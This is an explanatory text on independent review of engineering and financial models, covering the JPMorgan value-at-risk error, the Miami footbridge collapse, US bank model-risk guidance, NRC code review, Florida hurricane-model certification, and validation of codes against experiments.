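JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model halved a portfolio's calculated risk overnight, according to a Senate inquiry summarised in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The person who developed the model also ran it for the portfolio's manager. According to the bank's own report, quoted by Henrico Dolfing (2024), he had never built a value-at-risk model before and had too little support. The model ran through a chain of spreadsheets, and somebody had to copy and paste the figures from one to the next.

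One of these spreadsheets contained a formula that should have divided by the average of two numbers but divided by their sum, according to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5 percent of the average but only 4.8 percent of the sum. The mistake therefore halved every movement that passed through the formula. That made the market look calmer than it was and lowered the calculated value at risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported.

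The Model Review Group should have caught this. It did only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed, and it did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. That second comparison would have been easy, and the reviewers would have had to ask why the estimated risk had suddenly halved. They had seen at least some of the operational weaknesses, but may have been too rushed to insist on repairs. On 23 January the trader who supervised the model's developer told him by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's report found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

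On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about 2 billion dollars, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC. The total passed 6.2 billion, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. Another of the bank's risk models had indicated a possible loss of 6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed it.

The spreadsheet error did not cause the loss, since the positions would have been just as dangerous without it, but a correct figure would probably have forced an argument about them months earlier. The Model Review Group was managerially independent on paper, but the traders could still hurry it. Some risk managers in the investment office told the bank's investigators that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices.

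### The Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018 a concrete footbridge under construction at Florida International University, in Miami, fell onto a busy road and killed six people. FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge. Florida's transportation department requires a second firm to check unusual designs like this one, so FIGG hired Louis Berger, another engineering company.

The state wanted a full, separate verification of the design. Louis Berger's engineers built their own computer model, but only of the finished bridge, in which the main span would be joined to a shorter one. They did not model the stage at which the main span stood alone, or check the joints where the sloping members of the truss met the deck. One of those joints, at the north end of the main span, failed while the span was standing alone.

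The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, concluded in 2019 that FIGG had underestimated the load on the joint and overestimated its strength. It listed the inadequate peer review as a contributing cause and found that Louis Berger lacked the state qualification to review such a complex bridge. Louis Berger's reviewing engineer told the investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints and the construction sequence, but that the agreed fee and schedule did not allow for it.

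The reviewers were technically independent and would have had a fair chance of finding the error with the right scope, but their contract did not give them that scope. FIGG negotiated the price and scope of the check on its own work, and nobody at the university or the state compared what the reviewers had covered with how the contractors planned to build the bridge. A reviewer's certificate should therefore go directly to the authority that relies on it, and should list the stages and load cases that the review left out as well as stating that the design meets the requirements.

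Large cracks opened at the joint before the collapse. FIGG's engineers judged that they posed no safety problem, and the road stayed open while workers tightened steel rods in the cracked region. An independent review of that repair plan could still have saved lives, and the investigators faulted FIGG for not getting one.

### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank regulators had described much of what went wrong at JPMorgan nine months before it happened. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The guidance rests on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's limits and get it changed.

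The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they work separately from its developers and the bank does not pay them for approving it. Competence means enough technical skill to analyse the model in detail. Influence means enough authority and support from senior managers to get problems fixed. This goes further than IEEE's definition, which covers how to keep reviewers independent but includes little on whether anyone must act on their findings. The regulators also warned that users seldom question a model whose results favour them, and that warning fits an office whose measured risk had just halved.

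On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text with a much shorter one, known as SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge, and challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes.

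The new text puts less weight on who does the validation. According to the agencies, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick contrasts this with the 2011 text, which covered separate reporting lines, pay and authority in detail (*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Validation should still generally come before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation if it gives closer attention to the model's limits, informs the people concerned and considers controls such as a cap on use.

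Many banks buy their models. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methods, but hold that the principles still apply. The bank or an outside party should validate the model by learning how the vendor designed it and what data the vendor used. The bank should then keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes, and should document and justify any changes it makes to the model. Under the firmer 2011 text, banks were to require evidence from the vendor of how the model was developed and tested.

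The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may still need it. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion.

The text sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

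The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider novel and fast-changing, but it covers other AI models. It would normally apply to a neural network that scores loan applications, while a bank would have to rely on its general risk controls for a chatbot that drafts the loan officer's assessment. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

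The argument for the lighter approach is largely about wasted effort. Orrick reports complaints that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require those banks to validate their models every year. Skilled validators are scarce, and if a bank has them check every minor model on a fixed cycle, they have less time for the few that could ruin it. The JPMorgan case also partly supports the agencies' remark about structure. The bank had a separate review group, under guidance that was already in force, but the group missed a faulty formula that a careful comparison of results would probably have exposed.

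The same case also supports stressing structural independence. The review group gave way to traders because it was not independent enough in practice, and a text that plays down structure gives such a group less support in resisting them. An examiner can also check reporting lines in an afternoon, whereas judging rigour means redoing part of the work. And a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn the traders that the regulator will object to a breach of the guidance. The validator can still warn them of action over unsafe practices, but that action may come only after the damage.

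Two details of the new text would have suited the people hurrying JPMorgan's model along. They could have presented their wish for quick approval as an urgent business need. The new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. The value-at-risk model would still have counted because it applied statistical theory, but a careless bank could list the model and leave out the spreadsheets that fed it, and JPMorgan's faulty division was in one of those spreadsheets.

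For a small bank with a few purchased models, the lighter text probably reduces safety only a little and saves a meaningful amount of money. It is harder to defend for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, the group the agencies consider it most relevant to. These banks can afford separate reviewers, and their traders have the most to gain from a model that understates risk. They can still keep the stricter 2011 rules as their own policy, and their boards would do well to ask who inside the bank wants to drop them.

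## Reviewing the documents and the source code

An independent reviewer starts by reading. For accident codes, the NRC sets out the order of work in Section 15.0.2 (December 2005) of its Standard Review Plan, the handbook its staff follow when they assess an application. The section covers evaluation models, the agency's term for the codes plus the inputs, assumptions and procedures needed to calculate one kind of accident. Most of its steps would suit a simulator or a bank's risk model equally well.

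### Checking that the file is complete

In the acceptance review, NRC staff check that the developer has sent every required document, in enough detail for reviewers to begin without immediately asking for more. They list anything missing in a letter to the developer. The lead reviewer also works out which specialists the review needs, some of whom may work outside the NRC's licensing office.

The NRC asks for seven kinds of document:

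| Document | What it lets a reviewer detect |
|---|---|
| Overview of the whole method | A step that no other document covers, such as a hand calculation between two codes |
| Description of the accident, from the plant's starting state onwards | A phase of the accident that the code was never meant to handle |
| Code assessment, with the reason for choosing each test and the criteria for success | Tests chosen because the code does well on them |
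| Uncertainty of the result for a sample plant | An uncertainty larger than the safety margin |
| Theory manual | An equation used outside the conditions in which it holds |
| User manual | A result that depends on choices left to the analyst |
| Quality assurance plan | Changes that nobody recorded, or known errors that nobody corrected |

Developers who use the deliberately pessimistic method that US rules allow for cooling accidents may leave out the uncertainty calculation.

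### Reading the manuals

The theory manual lists the code's equations. Some are exact, such as those for conservation of mass, momentum and energy. These have more unknowns than equations, so the developer adds closure relationships, which supply the missing quantities and often come from experiments. The closure relationships deserve most of the reviewer's time, because each one holds only for a limited range of conditions. The NRC gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, under which a surface loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the fluid around it. A very hot fuel rod also radiates heat, so a code that relies on this law alone gives the wrong heat loss even if its exact equations are right.

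For each closure relationship, the reviewer can compare the range of the original data with the range of conditions in the accident. If a formula for steam cooling comes from tests at 20 to 70 times atmospheric pressure, and the accident ends at twice atmospheric pressure, the tests do not support using the formula for the last part of the accident. NRC reviewers also check the derivations and whether the model is detailed enough for the question. For example, a code that calculates one temperature for each slice of pipe cannot show hot water lying on top of cold.

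Reviewers check that the user manual gives clear instructions for every input and option. They also check that the code stops with an error message if an input is missing or out of range, or that a second person checks the inputs. If one code's output is used as input to another, the developer needs a written procedure for transferring the data. JPMorgan copied data by hand through a chain of spreadsheets, which probably would not have met this requirement.

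The NRC wants documents that a qualified engineer can follow without asking the people who wrote them. A reviewer can test this by giving the user manual to an engineer who has never run the code and asking them to run one of the developer's test cases. If the engineer's results differ from the developer's, the manual probably leaves something out.

### Fixing the version

The developer has to run all its tests with the frozen version, the exact version submitted for review. The NRC requires this because even "small" changes can alter results unexpectedly. If a developer validates version 4.1 against forty experiments, then corrects a steam formula and submits version 4.2, the forty comparisons were not made with the version under review. The developer has to justify using results from another version, and the NRC decides case by case whether to accept them.

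A code's settings matter as much as its version. If a developer used one heat-transfer option to match an experiment and another to model the power plant, the match would be no evidence that the plant calculation is right. The NRC therefore requires the same options in both calculations. A reviewer can check this by asking for the input files, comparing the settings, and rerunning one or two old cases to see whether the results are the same.

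### Asking questions in writing

If the NRC's staff still have doubts after reading the documents, they send the developer a formal list of questions, called a request for additional information. The agency advises reviewers to group the questions by issue and prefers that the developer add the answers to the code's documentation, so that later readers can follow the whole argument on each issue.

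This takes time. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NuScale's first reactor design, the forerunner of the US460, drew more than 4,000 questions, and that one round of question and answer typically takes 60 to 90 days. The staff can also audit the developer and examine calculations, software and records that it has not formally submitted. Audits are quicker, but anything the staff rely on for their decision must still go into the formal record.

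Reviewers learn more by asking for evidence that could expose a fault in the developer's work. For example, a reviewer can ask for the damping measured in each test, including the tests the developer left out, and compare those numbers with the value in the code. A request to justify the damping value is more likely to produce a long argument.

### Letting AI agents ask and answer

Dave and colleagues at two US national laboratories proposed having AI agents handle much of this correspondence, one acting for the regulator and another for the applicant. Each agent can search its own side's private documents. Every message between them goes into a permanent shared record, and a human must sign each formal question before it is sent.

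The scheme was tried on one mock review of a hypothetical application involving PRO-AID, software that monitors a sodium purification system for faults. The regulator's agent asked how the alarm was set. The applicant's agent answered that the software takes one reading a second, looks at 100 readings at a time, and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, which it said would mean fewer than one false alarm a day. The regulator's agent then asked about detection times and whether anyone had tested the settings. The applicant's agent cited 10,000 simulated runs with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent and named a validation report. The regulator's agent accepted this answer. The exchange took less than two minutes.

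A human reviewer should have objected, because a day contains 864 separate blocks of 100 seconds, and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each would give eight or nine false alarms a day. The applicant may have meant something else by the 1 percent, but the regulator's agent did not ask. It also did not open the validation report, and it accepted simulated faults as evidence without asking what model had produced them.

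The second exchange went better. The regulator's agent asked how the applicant had verified and validated the software, and learned after two rounds that the formal test reports were unfinished and that nobody independent had checked the preliminary results. The agent then drafted a formal request for the missing documents, which a human reviewer was due to approve, and the demonstration ended there.

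The mock review shows that agents can exchange questions in a fixed format and notice that a document is missing. The researchers did not plant errors or compare the agent with human reviewers, so the review does not test whether agents would notice a wrong equation. No real applicant or regulator took part. If both agents ran on the same underlying model, they might also fail on the same cases, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

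The paper's headline savings, 50 to 77 percent in cost and 65 percent in time, are calculated mainly from the researchers' own estimates of how much labour AI would replace. In their middle scenario, routine factual questions, the kind that the agents settled in two minutes, account for only $0.2 million of the $61 million saving. About 80 percent comes from complex engineering questions, which the demonstration did not attempt.

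### Reading the code: Florida's hurricane commission

The seven documents that the NRC requires do not include the source code. NRC reviewers confirm that programmers and outside experts checked the code during development, and they may audit the developer's quality programme, but the plan does not call for the agency's own staff to read the code. Florida goes further with hurricane models, which specialist companies sell to insurers. These models simulate thousands of storms, calculate the wind at each insured building, estimate the damage and add up what the insurer would pay.

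In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, Florida's legislature created a commission to judge hurricane loss models. It wanted to keep home insurance rates from being excessive or inadequate and to have an expert body settle disputes among actuaries over new methods. An insurer that files its rates with the state must use methods that the commission has found accurate or reliable and may not adjust them, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025).

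The commission has twelve seats. Seven belong to the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of its emergency management division, the heads of two state insurance bodies, two actuaries and a structural engineer. The state's chief financial officer appoints the other five members: an insurance company's actuary and four professors, one each in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology. On 1 November 2025 all five of those seats were vacant, so the commission had no member appointed for expertise in hurricanes, statistics or software. Seven members make a quorum, so one absence would have prevented a vote.

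It therefore depends heavily on its Professional Team, specialists whom the state hires under contract. The team had eleven listed members in late 2025, covering meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing.

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how buildings respond to wind), actuarial, and computer and information. A company submitting a model explains in writing how it meets each standard, and experts in each field sign certificates. Restating the standard is not an acceptable answer. If a required answer is missing or unclear, the commission sets a deadline for correcting it, and a company that misses the deadline must wait for the next edition.

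Some of the required results let a reviewer spot a fault without knowing anything about the code. The companies run their models on a set of imaginary houses. One is a wooden house built in 1980 with a gable roof, small nails and unprotected windows. Another, built in 2007 and also insured for $100,000, has a hip roof, metal straps and protected windows. If the model predicts a larger loss for the second house, something is wrong. Other houses differ only in their deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays, and the insurer's cost should fall as the deductible rises.

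The Professional Team sends the company a letter with detailed questions before visiting its offices. The company must make available the person responsible for each part of the model, along with the data and the code. The team has the company run the model while team members watch, to prevent the company from recalibrating it just to get good-looking results. If the company has been reviewed before, the team concentrates on what has changed but also checks some unchanged parts.

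The ten computer and information standards cover documentation, requirements, design, implementation, testing, revision and security. Before the visit, the company hands over its coding rules, a list of the software and data it bought from others, and the complete test procedures and results for each change to the model. Two standards are new in 2025. One covers tracing and tracking changes, and the other covers AI-based software engineering, on which companies must now hand over their policy.

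Tracing means following a published number back to the lines of code that produced it. The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, which a team led by Florida International University built with state money, has passed under all eleven editions of the standards from 2006 to 2023. Its submissions describe the wind, the damage and the insured cost as separate components. Suppose a submission gives an average yearly loss of $3 per $1,000 of cover for wooden houses in one ZIP code. A reviewer can ask the modellers to open the program that produced the number and work backwards through the deductible, the damage curve for wooden houses, the wind speeds in that ZIP code and the data on trees and buildings that slow the wind. At each stage, the reviewer compares the formula in the submission with the code for it.

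Earlier editions of the standards made it easier to check the source code against the documents by requiring a list that matched the terms in the documented equations with their names in the code. The commission intends to consider going further in 2027, with software that links each requirement to its design, code and tests so that an auditor can move between them. It expects to use the software for new code only.

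Companies refused to reveal their methods at public meetings because competitors were in the audience. In 2005 the legislature exempted trade secrets used to build a hurricane model from the state's open-records and open-meetings laws. Team members sign confidentiality agreements, delete their files before leaving, and may not discuss the secrets with the commissioners. Instead, the company presents the secrets to the commissioners in a closed, recorded session. The team attends to confirm that the material is the same as what the company showed them. If it differs significantly, the commission suspends the review.

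The commission votes in public, by roll call, after the closed session. It accepts a model only if a majority finds that the model meets every standard. A rejected company has 30 days to appeal, and the commission must hold a public meeting on the appeal within 60 days of receiving it. The commission can reopen standards that the model had already passed if new information casts doubt on those results. A company that loses its appeal must wait for the next edition of the standards. Acceptance is temporary and applies to a named version of the model on a named computer platform.

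The process is unusually thorough, but some errors can get through. A team concentrating on changes may miss a mistake in a part of the model that has not changed for ten years. The team verifies information but is not allowed to give an opinion on whether a model is appropriate. The commissioners make that judgement, so the empty expert seats are a serious weakness. The commission reviews each model separately, and its rules do not require anyone to explain why two accepted models give different losses for the same house. It defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, on the grounds that no hurricane model can match known facts exactly. If the standards omit something important, a model can leave it out and still count as accurate.

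### Checking the numbers

Reading the code shows whether it contains the right equations. The computer solves them approximately, usually by dividing the object into a mesh of small pieces or time into short steps. Three checks show whether the approximation is good enough.

The simplest is to refine the mesh until the answer settles. Imagine a plank that rests on a support at each end and carries a load of 100 kilonewtons (about 10 tonnes), spread evenly. Each support carries half the load, so the shear force, which tends to slice through the plank, is 50 kilonewtons at either end and falls steadily to zero in the middle. Suppose a code cuts the plank into equal pieces and reports one average shear force for each piece:

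| Pieces | Shear force in the end piece (kN) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 43.8 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 46.9 | 6.3% |
| 32 | 48.4 | 3.1% |

An analyst who stops at two pieces will design the plank for half the real force. The table also shows that a small change does not prove the error is small. Going from 16 to 32 pieces changes the answer by only 1.6 kilonewtons but still leaves it 1.6 kilonewtons too low. Because each doubling halves the error, a reviewer can add the last change to the last answer to get the correct force, 50 kilonewtons.

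Refinement cannot find a wrong equation or a wrong input. If the programmer had typed a load of 90 instead of 100, the answer would still settle, but at 45 instead of 50. To catch such errors, the reviewer compares the code's result with an exact solution, which for the plank is half the load at each end. The NRC requires this comparison wherever an exact solution exists. It also has reviewers confirm that the numerical method conserves mass, momentum and energy. If a reactor vessel starts with 100 tonnes of water and 40 leak out, a code that shows 57 tonnes remaining instead of 60 has lost 3 tonnes in its arithmetic.

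Where no exact solution exists, the tester can use the method of manufactured solutions from the first section. The table-tennis ball from the same section gives a small example. It obeys roughly

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 9.8 - 0.12\,v^2$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second, $t$ is the time in seconds, and the last term is air drag. The tester invents the answer $v = 3t$, a ball that keeps speeding up at a steady 3 metres per second every second. No real ball falls like this, but that does not matter. With $v = 3t$, the left side of the equation is 3 and the right side is $9.8 - 1.08t^2$. To make them equal, the tester adds $1.08t^2 - 6.8$ to the right side:

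$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 9.8 - 0.12\,v^2 + 1.08\,t^2 - 6.8$$

The exact solution of this altered equation is $v = 3t$, so a correct code must return 6 metres per second at $t = 2$ seconds. If the programmer typed 0.012 for the drag instead of 0.12, the code returns about 8.4.

The invented solution has to test every part of the equation. If the tester had invented a ball that hangs motionless in the air, the drag would have been zero throughout and the typing error would have gone unnoticed.

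### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord near Stavanger to test it before fitting the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 large hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as the platform's legs. The triangular gap where three round cells met was called a tricell. The tricells were open to the sea, so the water in them pressed harder on the cell walls as the base went down.

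At a depth of about 65 metres, one of these walls gave way. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the bottom of the fjord. Everyone on board escaped. The loss was roughly $700 million.

Investigators at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF found two causes. The steel reinforcement was poorly anchored at the critical point, and the designers had made a serious error in the stress calculation. They had used NASTRAN, a well-established program that divides a structure into small elements, but their mesh around the tricells was too coarse and some of its elements were badly distorted. The calculation underestimated the shear stress in the tricell walls by 47 percent, so the real stress was almost twice the calculated one and the designers made the walls too weak. After the accident, a more careful analysis with a finer mesh predicted failure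 at 62 metres, within 3 metres of the actual depth.

NASTRAN's equations were correct, so a reviewer who checked only the program would have passed it. The mesh was specific to this calculation, so someone had to check it too. Rerunning the analysis with smaller elements around the tricells would have shown a higher shear stress. So would a hand calculation, since a tricell wall under water pressure behaves much like the loaded plank, with each end carrying about half the load. Norwegian engineers designed the replacement largely by hand, using pre-computer methods, and finished before the new computer results arrived.

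An analyst using a reactor code divides the pipes and vessel into blocks, which are the equivalent of a mesh. The NRC asks for a diagram of these blocks for each test and counts the choice of blocks as a source of uncertainty.

### Writing the findings

The NRC's staff end their review by writing a safety evaluation report that accepts or rejects the evaluation model for its intended use. To accept the model, they must show that it gets "the right answer for the right reasons", with no sign that the developer adjusted the code to produce one particular result or that two errors cancel out.

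The report also has to record how the staff reviewed each area, and which areas they did not review and why. If Louis Berger had included such a list in its check of the Florida footbridge, it would have had to state that it did not review the stage at which the main span stood alone.

Acceptance usually comes with conditions, for example that the code is valid only for breaks below a certain size or only with a certain option switched on. The staff must explicitly address any restrictions left over from earlier reviews and make sure that the developer copies every restriction into its own documentation. The NRC warns that restrictions which appear only in the staff's report have turned out not to be legally enforceable. Analysts are also likely to miss them, since someone who opens the user manual years later may never see the staff's report.

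## Testing the code against experiments

Once the documents and the source code have passed review, the reviewer needs experiments on every process that the ranking table marks as important.

### Building the set

A separate-effects test isolates one or a few physical processes. An early example used a straight pipe, 4 metres long and 7 centimetres wide, full of water at 240°C and about 70 times atmospheric pressure. Experimenters opened the pipe by breaking a glass disc, and gauges along it recorded the pressure and temperature as the water flashed into steam. In 1973, six American institutions calculated this test with codes that assumed water and steam always have the same temperature. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000), the comparison showed that temperature differences between the two matter when pressure falls fast. The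 pipe contained little else that could have explained the mismatch between the calculations and the measurements.

An integral-effects test lets the important processes interact. Semiscale, a facility in Idaho, had a vessel with nine electrically heated rods, a steam generator, a simulated pump, a simulated broken pipe and an emergency water supply. A test there could show whether steam from the core holds back the emergency water, which no test of a single pipe can do. But if a code gets an integral test wrong, a reviewer may not be able to tell which of its models caused the error. The NRC therefore requires both integral and separate-effects tests. Developers use separate-effects tests to find how wrong each model could be, and integral tests to check that the code gets the interactions right.

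The reviewer can then compare the conditions in the accident with those in the tests. The numbers below are invented and continue the example of a small break in a reactor pipe.

| Process | Pressure during the accident (atmospheres) | Pressure in the tests (atmospheres) | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow out of the break | 2 to 155 | 10 to 160, on two rigs of different size | Asks how much water still leaves below 10 atmospheres, and accepts the gap if it is very little |
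| Cooling of the hot rods by steam and droplets | 2 to 70 | 20 to 70, on one rig | Asks for tests between 2 and 20 atmospheres, and on a second rig |
| Refilling of the core | 2 to 50 | 1 to 60, on three rigs | Accepts the coverage |

A real table also covers flow, temperature and geometry, and can be very long. *Development, Validation and Assessment of the TRACE Thermal-Hydraulics Systems Code*, by Bajorek, Bernard and colleagues, describes how NRC staff tested TRACE, the agency's own code for cooling accidents. They first calculated basic problems such as friction in a pipe, then simulated separate-effects tests and tests from ten integral facilities, nearly 300 simulations in all. Small breaks needed different facilities from large ones. For each new reactor design, the staff make their own ranking of phenomena as early in the review as they can, to leave time for new experiments.

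Most integral tests use electrically heated rods, so they don't test a code's models of the heat from radioactive decay or of the reaction between steam and the zirconium cladding, according to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). A developer has to estimate the uncertainty of those models from other tests.

Real plants also produce data during start-up tests and occasional faults. ONR wants developers to use these data where practical and encourages operators to keep them. The NRC generally accepts them only as supporting evidence, because a plant's instruments seldom record enough detail to test a particular model. That caution makes sense for a single formula, but plant data have the advantage over test-rig data of coming from the full-size machine.

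### From a small facility to the full plant

Integral facilities are small because of cost, so engineers use a scaling analysis to argue that their results apply to a reactor. For example, if a reactor holds 300 tonnes of water, a test facility with the same height but a thousandth of the volume holds 300 kilograms. A break of 100 square centimetres in the reactor might let out 200 kilograms a second. At the same pressure and temperature, water escapes through each square centimetre at roughly the same rate, so a hole of 0.1 square centimetres in the facility would let out about 0.2 kilograms a second. At these rates, both would empty in 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes. Semiscale's designers used this rule, giving the facility the same ratio of volume to break area as a large reactor.

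But matching one ratio distorts others. The facility is as tall as the reactor but has a thousandth of its cross-section, so its widths are smaller by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. Each kilogram of water in its vessel touches about 32 times as much wall, so hot steel can boil off a far larger share of the water than it would in the reactor.

The pipes are also 32 times narrower, which can change the kind of flow inside them. Whether a flow is smooth or turbulent depends on the Reynolds number:

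$$Re = \frac{vD}{\nu}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the water, $D$ is the diameter of the pipe, and $\nu$ is the water's viscosity divided by its density. In a round pipe, flow is usually smooth below about 2,300 and turbulent well above that. Turbulent water carries heat much better. If the reactor's pipe is 80 centimetres wide, the facility's is 2.5 centimetres wide, and hot water gives these numbers:

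| Phase of the accident | Speed | Reynolds number in the reactor | Reynolds number in the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with the pumps still turning | 2 m/s | 13 million | 400,000 |
| Late, with gravity alone moving the water | 1 cm/s | 64,000 | 2,000 |

In the early phase, the flow is turbulent in both the reactor and the test facility, so the facility represents the reactor fairly well. Later, the flow is still turbulent in the reactor but smooth in the facility, so a code could match the facility perfectly with a formula that is wrong for the reactor. ONR warns inspectors that a facility can seldom resemble the plant throughout an accident, because the dominant processes change from phase to phase. The late phase has become more important because several new reactor designs move emergency water by gravity instead of pumps, and the staff who developed TRACE had to test it specifically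 for slow flows.

Testing a code at several scales can show whether its errors change with size. Suppose a code calculates temperatures that are 20°C too high for a facility at a thousandth of full size, correct at a hundredth, and 20°C too low at a tenth. The average error is zero, but the trend suggests its temperatures will be about 40°C too low for the reactor. The NRC's 1989 guide rejects a code that cannot handle changes of scale if its errors are on the unsafe side.

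### How a comparison can mislead

Many developers tune their codes by recalculating a test with different inputs, options or blocks until the result fits. Analysts may, for instance, multiply the calculated flow out of a break by a correction factor. If a developer chose a factor of 0.8 because it matched six tests, the code will agree with those six tests whether or not the factor is right for a reactor. ONR wants such tests left out of the validation set. Tuning to a long series of similar tests on one rig is harder to spot, since the code may match the next test on that rig very well only because the tuning has compensated for the rig's peculiarities, such as the heat its walls lose. The reviewer should ask which data the developers used for every formula and constant, remove the tests that supplied the data from the list, and check whether the remaining tests come from more than one facility.

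Developers can also choose tests that their code handles well. ONR calls these "comfortable" experiments and tells inspectors to ask why the developer left out others that seem relevant. To do this, a reviewer needs a list of relevant experiments that does not come from the developer. For reactors, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, keeps collections of experiments for checking codes, intended for experts other than the codes' developers. It is also worth asking for every comparison the developer ran, including any missing from the report.

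Two errors can cancel out. The falling-ball program with mistyped gravity gave the right time for the table-tennis ball's 20-metre drop, but it gave a landing speed of nearly 14 metres per second, when the real ball lands at about 9. Anyone who had measured the speed as well as the time would have caught the mistake. For the same reason, the NRC requires developers to compare their results with every important quantity that the experimenters measured. If a code gets the peak cladding temperature right but the amount of water in the vessel wrong, the temperature is probably right by luck.

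Finally, a test can mislead if its calculation is set up differently from the one in the safety case. A reviewer should compare the options, which the NRC requires to be the same in both, and how each calculation divides the equipment into blocks. If the analysts cut a 4-metre bundle of rods into 40 blocks for the test but a 4-metre reactor core into 10 for the safety case, the test shows the accuracy of a finer calculation than the one in the safety case. The procedure that ONR recommends, which the NRC developed, lets a developer use different blocks only after working out how much error the difference adds.

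### Predicting without seeing the result

An analyst who knows the measured result can tune without meaning to, by looking for mistakes only when the answer is wrong. To prevent this, the experimenters can withhold the result. ONR distinguishes three versions:

- Analysts make a pre-test calculation before the experiment takes place, so they have to assume its starting conditions. If the experimenters then start with hotter water than planned, the prediction may miss for reasons unrelated to the code.
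- For a blind calculation, which usually follows the experiment, the analysts receive the actual starting conditions but not the results. A mismatch is then more clearly the fault of the code or its user.
- A double-blind calculation is a blind calculation for a facility that the analyst has never modelled before. This removes any advantage from earlier practice on the same rig.

Analysing a new reactor for a safety case most resembles a double-blind calculation, because the analysts have no earlier accidents in that reactor to practise on. ONR wants validation reports to include blind or double-blind calculations whenever possible.

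Since the 1970s, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has organised exercises called International Standard Problems, in which institutions from many countries calculate the same experiment. In the blind exercises, the organisers withhold the measurements until everyone has submitted an answer. By the end of 1999, the agency had run more than 40 exercises, some blind and some open.

Some experiments were uninformative because their conditions were not known well enough to test a code against them. In 1976, fourteen institutions from fourteen countries calculated how water escapes from a heated tube. Their results differed widely, and they could not agree why. The instruments on the test section were inadequate, and the participants were confused about the starting conditions.

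### Twenty-one predictions of one experiment

International Standard Problem 45 was a blind exercise on what happens when operators pour water onto an overheated reactor core. The water adds steam, which reacts with the hot zirconium cladding and releases hydrogen, which can explode. On 13 December 2000, engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany heated a bundle of 21 rods, 20 of them electrically, in a flow of steam and argon. They held it at about 1,500 kelvin (roughly 1,200°C) for over an hour to grow a layer of oxide on the cladding, raised the power until the hottest part was near 2,200 kelvin, and then flooded the bundle from below. It cooled in about 250 seconds and stayed largely intact. It released about 31 grams of hydrogen before the flooding and another 4.6 grams during it.

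Twenty-one participants from 15 countries predicted the results with eight different codes. They knew the shape of the rig, the electrical power, and the inlet flow and temperature. They also had results from earlier experiments on the same rig, so the exercise was not double-blind for anyone who had used those results to adjust a model. Each participant had to submit about 400 quantities.

Hering, Homann and Lamy (2002), in *Comparison Report on the Blind Phase of the OECD International Standard Problem*, found that most participants calculated the heating phase fairly well. Eight of them came within 15 percent of the measured hydrogen before the flooding, or between about 26 and 36 grams. After the flooding, the spread in this main group grew to 40 percent either way, or about 21 to 50 grams for a measured total of 36. The spread across all 21 was wider, because the organisers had left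 what they considered obvious user errors out of the main group.

Some of the largest disagreements were between people using the same code. Several SCDAPSIM users had switched on an option that assumes the oxide layer shatters when water hits it, exposing fresh metal. Their hydrogen figures were too high by a factor of five. In the experiment, the oxide was thick enough to protect the metal. In some participants' calculations, the heat going into the bundle roughly equalled the heat coming out plus the heat stored, but in others it did not, even with the same version of the same code.

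Other results were further off. The best group of calculations for the rising water differed by 100 seconds over a process that took about 300, and their final water levels ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 metres. Some participants calculated hardly any rise. A few calculated that the cladding would swell and burst long before the flooding, and one calculated blockages that did not happen.

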